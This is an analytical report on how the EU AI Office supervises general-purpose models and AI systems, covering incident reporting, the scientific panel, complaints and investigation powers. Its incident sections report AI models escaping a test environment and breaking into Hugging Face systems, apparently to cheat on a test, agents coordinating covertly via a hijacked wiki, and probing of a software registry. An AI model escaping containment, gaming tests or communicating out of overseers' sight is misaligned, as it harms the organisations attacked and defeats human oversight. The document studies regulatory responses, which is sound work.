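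The European Parliament objected to making the AI Office's powers exclusive and wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the Office took no enforcement action. The Netherlands had warned of this enforcement gap in February. According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), by 17 April the only difference between Parliament and the Council on the AI Office's powers over systems was whether national authorities could step in this way. The note asked governments whether they could accept Parliament's approach, but warned that more work was needed to clarify how national authorities and the AI Office would act alongside each other.

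Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May that kept the AI Office's exclusivity. In exchange, a national authority can ask the Office to assess a suspected breach, and the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it will not act. This is much less than Parliament wanted, because a refusal does not return the case to the national authority. The governments' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, and the European Union published the regulation on 24 July.

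Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission had proposed to carry out these assessments itself for systems under the AI Office. Parliament and the Council agreed to limit this role too, so the Commission is now responsible for the assessments but must give the work to notified bodies, the organisations that member states approve for such checks.

### Is central supervision justified?

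The argument for central supervision rests on four premises: few companies develop general-purpose models, few people know how to examine them, 27 national authorities would interpret the same rules differently, and the harm crosses borders. If all four are true, one EU authority should be able to supervise better than the national ones. Each premise is plausible, but they support central supervision of models more strongly than of systems.

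The efficiency argument for supervision by the AI Office assumes that a handful of companies make most of the leading models. The AI Office can then get to know each company well, and each company has only one supervisor to deal with. But these companies can make a very large number of products, in fields from education to recruitment. Poland warned that if the market keeps concentrating, most AI supervision could in effect move to the EU level. The Netherlands feared a similar result because it expected general-purpose models to become easier to develop, so that many smaller organisations would make their own and fall under the AI Office too. They could both be right, since a few companies can dominate the market while many small ones develop models for their own use.

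Germany favoured a narrower rule than Article 75, which applies to any general-purpose model. It supported central supervision of large platforms and of systems from providers of models with systemic risk, unless Annex I covered those systems. This would have fitted the first premise better, because few companies make models with systemic risk.

Having few providers and one supervisor also concentrates political pressure, because a company or foreign government that wants weaker enforcement has to persuade only the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and proposes laws. Austria argued that police and judicial systems need an independent national supervisor, and that an EU authority could not do the job if it "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". This is a serious objection, though national authorities also face pressure, especially from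 large employers in their own countries. The evidence so far is mixed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had promised to keep enforcing the rules and to seek an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance. Slow enforcement could reflect political caution or a shortage of staff, and outsiders could not easily tell which.

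The second premise rests on a real shortage of staff. In July 2026, days before the AI Office's enforcement powers over models began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the EU struggles to staff one such team, it can hardly expect to staff 27. However, the same shortage may leave the AI Office with too few people for its new tasks. The European Commission estimated that supervising AI systems and running a test environment for them would take 53 full-time posts. It could fill 15 by moving existing staff but needed new money for the other 38. The compromise of May 2026 lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but the Office has to pay the investigators first.

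Central supervision may also discourage member states from building expertise. The Commission presented lower national costs as an advantage of its proposal, since member states would no longer supervise the systems that moved to the AI Office. A finance ministry could easily take this as a reason to give its authority less funding. Yet the authority still has to examine hiring tools from unrelated firms, credit scorers and grid controllers, many of which will contain the same models. It also has to help the AI Office with investigations on its territory. This work needs many of the same skills, but the authority will get less practice on the leading labs' products. The Dutch government also said that the AI Office may lack expertise in the field where a system is used. For example, staff who can test a language model may not know how a school grades exams.

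The third premise is strongest for a product that is the same everywhere. If a lab offers one chatbot across the EU, it makes little sense for one country to accept its safeguards and another to reject them. Recital 4 of the AI Omnibus asks the Commission and national authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. But Article 75 removes the risk of divergence only for the systems whose supervision it centralises. National authorities still interpret the same rules for every other provider and for most deployers. In some cases Article 75 creates a new divergence, because the AI Office and a national authority could reach opposite conclusions about two identical hiring tools. Germany objected that the rule makes supervision depend on who developed the model rather than on the system's risk.

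Ireland objected more cautiously, wanting to see whether the Digital Services Act's new division of supervision between the Commission and national authorities had worked before the EU centralised more. Its authorities also had more to lose than most, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The objection could still be right, particularly as the AI Omnibus went ahead without an impact assessment.

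Cross-border harm is the best argument for central supervision of models, because no national authority can correct a faulty model for the entire market. The argument also largely holds for a lab's main chatbot, but it is weaker for a tool that the lab's sister company sells to schools in one country. Estonia's proposal to limit the AI Office to cross-border cases would have left such a tool with the national authority, but supervisors would then have had to argue about what counts as cross-border.

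Supervision from Brussels has a disadvantage when the harm is local. A national authority knows the language, the labour law and the local employers, and people are more likely to complain to it than to the AI Office. If it finds that the sister company's tool discriminates against speakers of a regional language, the AI Office may reasonably decide that a larger case elsewhere matters more. Under the AI Act, the authority then cannot act against the company, although it can still act against the employers that use the tool. It may also have to wait up to four months to learn that the AI Office will not take the case.

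## How warnings reach the AI Office

The AI Office is rarely the first to see a problem, so it depends on warnings from providers, independent experts, national authorities, and people who work with AI or use it. The AI Act gives each group its own route to the Office, but the Office does not have to answer every group. The best test of these routes so far is an incident in July 2026, about two weeks before the Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models.

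### The Hugging Face incident

During an internal cybersecurity test, models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped from their test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model.

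Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

It is less clear when the AI Office found out. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (Gao, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public. This statement appears in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic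 After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an anonymous article. (Anthropic's incident was similar: its models had broken into three organisations during tests.)

The official's version is more likely to be right, because Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. Benifei may not have known about a private notice. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have published the date of the notice, so "before it became public" could mean before Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July or only before OpenAI's announcement five days later.

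Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises these findings from the technical report that the company released on 26 August. The most useful warning would therefore have had to come from inside OpenAI, before the attack.

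### Serious incident reports from model providers

The main route for a case like this is the provider's report to the AI Office, which Article 55(1)(c) requires "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. As the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing. This should make providers a little less reluctant to report early.

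"Without undue delay" is vague, but the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, including OpenAI. These include five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI became aware of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July, it had until 21 July to report it.

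It is reasonable to count the reporting deadline from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know, but this gives a provider with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring. If OpenAI's staff had understood the early signs, the company might have had to report weeks sooner. The Office could treat poor monitoring as a breach of the separate duties to assess and mitigate risks, but the warning would be late by then.

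It can also be hard to tell which incidents are serious enough to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack and critical infrastructure kept running, so to meet the definition in Article 3(49), the attack would probably have to count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, for example if it exposed personal data. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the Code is voluntary.

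Two other incidents at OpenAI were harder to classify. In the spring, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for about two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. The agents stole nothing and caused no harm that anyone has been able to measure, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

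Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it was made. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI did not file one.

The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

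A narrow reading works badly for early warning, though it is understandable for an event without victims. Agents coordinating for two months without their developer noticing is a sign of possible loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must assess. The AI Office would probably learn more from such a case than from many incidents that cause minor damage. In mid-September, OpenAI announced its own framework for faster reporting, but the framework is voluntary and the company can change it at any time.

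Article 55 does not say what the Office must do when it receives a report, but the Commission seems to read reports closely. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that providers had to be precise about the measures they planned.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

A provider has to report an incident only if the Act applies to the model at the time, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model still in testing. The question concerns Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google said on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

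The narrow reading relies on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He adds that the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

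The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Other parts of the Act support this view, since Article 55 covers risks from developing a model and Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission of a model before training has finished. A supporter of the narrow reading could reply that a provider only has to complete its risk assessment by the release date. The early notice is harder to explain, because it would make little sense if the Act did not cover unreleased models at all.

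The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test arguably takes place in such conditions once a model reaches another company's live systems. But a court might not accept this argument if the model got there by accident, because the lawmakers were thinking of planned trials.

The Hugging Face case is easier than this debate suggests because one of the models involved had already been released. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe and that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which complicates the case, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still involved.

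Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise conclude that the incident was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If an unreleased model had escaped on its own, the AI Office would have had to rely on the Commission's broad reading. Herbosch is also a member of the scientific panel.

The broad reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because developers run their most demanding tests before release and are most likely to discover dangerous behaviour then. But the narrow reading has enough support in the text that a provider could defend a decision not to report. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify the matter through the Code, guidance or a separate reporting mechanism. He makes a comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Guidance would help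 providers that want to comply, but it could not extend the law if a court preferred the narrow reading. The first opportunity for a decision may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Incident reports on high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. They normally report to national market surveillance authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the deadlines start once the provider knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may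 send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The AI Omnibus changed the rules so that providers of systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence report to the Office instead, under paragraph 1a of *Article 75*. The Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

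The authority that the Office must inform may not be in the country where the harm happened. Suppose the hiring tool from the lab's sister company wrongly rejects hundreds of applicants in Portugal, and the sister company's legal representative is in Ireland. The Office must inform the Irish authority, but paragraph 1a does not mention the Portuguese authority, even though the Portuguese authority supervises the employers that use the tool. The Office would do well to inform both.

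If an unrelated firm makes the same tool, the report goes to a national authority first. Under Article 73(11) of the 2024 text, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. These notifications could become one of the best sources of evidence about models, because they would bring together incidents involving different products from across the EU. The AI Office's ability to connect these incidents will depend on whether the reports identify the underlying model.

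This route will probably matter only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules for listed uses begin to apply. It could not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve a high-risk system.

### Qualified alerts and the scientific panel

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office without waiting for a provider to report anything. Under Article 90, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, it may issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must be about a particular model, so a general concern about AI agents would not be enough.

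An alert must give reasons and name the provider's point of contact. It must also describe the relevant facts and include any other information the panel considers relevant, which can come from the panel's own research (ai-act-law.eu). At least a simple majority of the members must approve the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces part of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. The panel then sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface.

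After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers over model providers to assess the matter, but must first inform the AI Board. Article 90 sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to explain a decision not to act. These requirements are surprisingly weak for a warning that a majority of the EU's appointed experts have approved.

The Commission announced the appointments to the panel on 1 June 2026, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), at least four-fifths of the experts should be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's list of members includes 11 people from elsewhere, such as the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.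 The panel members' fields range from cyber offence and biological risks to the measurement of training compute.

During their term, experts on the panel may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must also declare relevant jobs, consultancy work and research support from the past five years. These rules do more to protect the panel's independence from companies than from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, which assigns members to tasks in consultation with the chair. The panel also needs the secretariat's agreement for its rules of procedure and for any hearing at which it gathers evidence from outsiders for an alert.

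Lack of pay could also discourage alerts. The Commission pays experts who lead or contribute to tasks the AI Office has requested, but members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may have to do so unpaid. The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, also includes Alessandro Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. His dual role may help the two bodies work together, but it is awkward if the panel wants to warn the Office about something its advisers have underestimated.

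The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, attended by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed the prospect of AI that improves itself and whether people can still monitor what models do. Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. When it first met in person, at its second regular meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and the main types of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

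There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, and the Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings don't mention one. An alert could have gone unpublished, because the call for experts requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with some exceptions, but does not list alerts. If there was no alert, the panel may have seen no need for one, since the Office already knew about the incidents and was asking for the panel's advice. Informal advice is also quicker than a vote of 60 people. But the duty to inform the AI Board before the Commission acts applies only to formal alerts, so national governments may hear less about the experts' concerns when the panel advises informally.

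### Complaints and whistleblowers

Downstream providers can complain to the Commission if they believe that a model provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The recruitment firm could use it if the lab refused to explain what its model can and cannot do. The firm may also notice early if an update to the model changes how its tool ranks older applicants. But it depends on the lab for its product and may prefer to ask the lab for a fix, or switch to another model, before complaining to a supervisor.

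Under Article 85, as Gao explains, any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach in an area where the AI Office has exclusive competence. A user could, for example, report a chatbot built by the same lab as its underlying model. A rejected job applicant would have to know who made the model and who made the hiring tool to work out whether to complain to the Office or to a national authority. Most applicants will not know that, so the authorities will need to forward misdirected complaints to one another.

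The whistleblower tool, which Fortune (2026) describes as a tool for tech workers, lets people who work with AI providers report possible breaches confidentially. It is the only way the Office can get information from inside a company without the company's cooperation. Some current and former employees of AI companies have already voiced their safety concerns publicly, so some would probably use it. In the wiki case, an employee could have told the Office during the weeks when OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew and said nothing.

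A whistleblower's report is usually incomplete. An engineer may see a worrying log without knowing whether colleagues have already fixed the problem. Like a complaint, the report gives the AI Office a reason to look further, and the Office needs enough staff to sort important tips from misunderstandings.

### Requests from national authorities

Under Article 88(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a national market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority do its own work. For example, the authority investigating the hiring tool could ask the AI Office to test the underlying model for age bias. Article 88(2) does not prescribe a form for the request, but it also sets no deadline and does not require the Office to give reasons if it refuses.

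The procedure for AI systems under the Office's exclusive competence is much more detailed. The AI Omnibus added it as paragraph 2a of *Article 75*, and it works as follows:

1. A market surveillance authority finds "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect that the provider or deployer of such a system has broken the rules. A single unverified complaint would probably not be enough.
2. The authority writes a reasoned request. It must identify itself and the company, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain its suspicion. It must also describe any negative effects.
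3. The request goes to the AI Office through the country's single point of contact. Most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, so some authorities may have had no clear way to send one.
4. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request. It has to consider the request seriously, but it does not have to agree. The authority must help with any investigation. (The text refers to paragraph 1a for this help, but that paragraph is about incident reports. It presumably means paragraph 1b, on cooperation.)
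5. The Office must reply without undue delay, and within four months at the latest. It tells the contact point either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not.
6. If it goes ahead, the Office periodically informs the contact point about major developments and the outcome, but leaves out confidential information.

An authority is therefore guaranteed a reasoned answer if it suspects a problem with the lab's own chatbot, but not if it suspects that the lab's model is causing problems in other companies' products. For systemic risk, the guarantee seems more important in the second case, because a fault in the model can spread to every product built on it, while a fault in the chatbot may go no further.

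Four months is also a long time for a fast-moving risk. Paragraph 2a took effect on 27 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. If an authority had sent a request about a covered system that day, the Office could have waited until 27 November to say whether it would act. Between those dates, OpenAI published its technical report, the wiki and RubyGems incidents became public, and Google disclosed its own incident. A provider can also replace a model in that time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using a different one.

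The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, so a deadline shorter than four months could lead to hasty refusals. Four months may also be acceptable for the many requests that will concern slower problems, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers in some languages. The duty to avoid undue delay should make the Office answer urgent requests sooner, though paragraph 2a does not define what is urgent.

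The Office has four months to say whether it intends to act, but a correction could take much longer, and the national authority cannot order one itself in the meantime. In urgent cases, the Office could send a first reply within a few days saying whether it is considering immediate measures. This would be more useful than a shorter deadline for every request, and it would not require a change to the law.

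### What the routes could have delivered in July

The next table applies each route to the Hugging Face attack. It assumes that the complaint and whistleblower tools were already available and leaves aside the dispute about testing before release.

| Route | What the AI Office could have learned or done |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident report | Which models were involved and what OpenAI planned to change; due by 21 July under the Code if OpenAI first became aware on 16 July |
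| Incident report on a high-risk system | Nothing, because no high-risk system was involved |
| Qualified alert | Independent advice on what the attack meant for the EU, once the experts had enough facts and 31 of them agreed |
| Complaint by a downstream provider | Very little, because firms that build on OpenAI's models cannot see its internal tests |
| Complaint by the public | Hugging Face could have described the attack, but could not have named OpenAI before 21 July |
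| Whistleblower's report | The early signs inside OpenAI, possibly weeks before the attack |
| National request under Article 88(2) | A reason to look into OpenAI's models, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August |
| National request under Article 75(2a) | Nothing at the time, because the procedure did not exist until 27 July |

Without OpenAI's cooperation, only a whistleblower could have warned the Office before the attack. OpenAI could have warned the Office, but only if the company had recognised the signs and decided to report them before they met the definition of a serious incident.

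After the attack, the AI Office depended mainly on OpenAI to explain what had happened. Hugging Face took its own evidence to law enforcement, but none of these routes requires the police to tell the Office when they suspect that an AI model has attacked a company.

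## Investigating a model together: requests, evaluations and inspections

A warning gives the AI Office a reason to investigate a model, but the Office still has to find out what happened and make the provider fix the problem. It can do almost all of this without national authorities if the case is about a general-purpose model. When the case is about an AI system, such as the provider's own chatbot, the Office must tell national authorities much more and can ask them for help.

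### From the first question to a fine

The Office will normally start by requesting information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office cannot judge a provider's compliance without reliable information about its models.

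Article 91 does not mention the AI Board or national authorities. The Commission does not have to tell them when it sends a request, and they cannot block the request.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. The Office must consult the Board first. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, but a provider could probably challenge one that began without this consultation. Article 92 does not specify how much the Office must tell the Board or how long the Board has to respond.

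To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it, and tools for inspecting and changing its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

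The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because a provider that could see the tests might adjust the model to pass them. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. Access to the weights could therefore mean working on the provider's computers without taking a copy.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, while other experts normally have to answer a public call. The Commission must check whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and review the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can raise reasoned concerns about an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

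The next step is to make the provider change something. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request:

- Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU.
- Steps to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
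- Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission cannot use the first kind of measure to request compliance with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If it concludes that a lab's model can escape too easily from its test environment, it would have to evaluate the model, which requires consulting the Board, or use the much more severe power to restrict it. Alternatively, if the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider that fears a fine has good reason to offer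 such commitments, so this may well become the usual outcome.

Article 93 gives neither the Board nor national authorities a role, even when the Commission withdraws a model. This is hard to justify, because withdrawing a model could disable hiring tools, hospital software and banking products from hundreds of companies, and national authorities supervise most of those products. The Office would be wise to warn these authorities, but the article doesn't require it to.

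In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before an investigation ends, including keeping a model off the market. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that an implementing regulation cannot create such a strong power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The implementing regulation provides for these measures only before the Commission opens formal proceedings, so it is unclear whether the Commission can still order them afterwards.

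Finally, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Unlike the first power in Article 93, this power covers breaches of Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

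Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The Commission sets deadlines for requests for information case by case, with no 21-day minimum, and can extend them if the provider gives good reasons. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

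The Commission informs the Board of fines "as appropriate". National authorities hear of them only through the press or their country's representative on the Board.

| Step in a case about a model | AI Board | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | No role | No role |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office must consult it first | No role |
| Corrective measures, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | No role | No role |
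| Interim measures (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | No role | No role |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission informs it "as appropriate" | No role |

Neither the Board nor a national authority can block any of these steps. Member states had more influence over the general procedure, because a committee of their representatives gave an opinion on the implementing regulation before the Commission adopted it.

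National authorities can still contribute evidence, and the regulation partly protects their contributions from disclosure. A provider facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, but this right does not cover the internal documents and correspondence of national authorities, the Board or the scientific panel. The Commission may, however, disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

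### The first requests

The AI Office has so far mainly used the first of these powers, requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Office sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia on 24 August 2026. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to dozens of companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

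The questions varied by company. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that in October she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models among the topics.

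The legal form of these requests is slightly confusing. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 does not treat simple requests differently from others. It states that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. The requests concerned duties for models, so Article 91 was presumably their basis, and a provider that treated its answer as optional because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

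dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. According to Constantin, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This topic goes beyond the incidents and would be relevant to any supervisor that relies on a provider's monitoring.

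The Commission has not yet made a decision. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg expected formal proceedings in December, but they could be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

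A fine for such a failure would raise a timing problem as well as the dispute over whether the Act covers testing. Both companies' incidents happened before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, so the companies could argue that it may not punish earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that their risk assessment was still inadequate after that date. It is in no danger of running out of time, because the implementing regulation gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing infringement ends. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years.

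The Commission did not have to involve national authorities in either round of questions, and the press accounts do not mention any taking part. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their models had affected organisations in the EU, although national cybersecurity agencies or police forces might also know. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask them, because it covers only requests to providers.

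So far, the Office has mostly had to rely on what the companies tell it. In November, The Future Society and two other groups called on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. An evaluation would be the obvious way to check those claims, and it would finally give member states a say through the Board. But Uuk writes that the Board won't meet again until early March. If the Office wants to evaluate a model before then, it will probably have to consult the Board in writing or call an extra meeting.

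### When the case is about an AI system

For AI systems under its exclusive competence, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority and must work much more closely with its national counterparts. The AI Omnibus added the procedure for this, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page sets out most of it.

Suppose the Office suspects that the hiring tool from the lab's sister company infers job applicants' emotions from video interviews, which could be a banned practice. The sister company is based in Ireland, and a public employment agency in Portugal uses the tool. The Office may start a formal investigation once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but it can ask questions before that.

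The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A decision is stronger, and the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice. Either way, the Office must send the Irish authority a copy. If the Office instead asked the lab about the underlying model, Article 91 would not require it to send anyone a copy.

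The Office can also inspect the company's premises, after informing the Irish authority. Its officials may enter offices, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent power to enter a model provider's offices. If the company obstructs an inspection, the Irish authority must help and, where appropriate, ask for police assistance. The inspection power covers only premises in the EU, so it may achieve little if the engineers and servers are in California, and remote inspections will often be more useful.

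Where national law requires a court to authorise an inspection, the Office must apply for permission. The judge may check only whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive, and can refuse permission if they are. The judge cannot demand the Office's case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. National courts, rather than supervisors, therefore hold the closest thing to a national veto in either kind of case.

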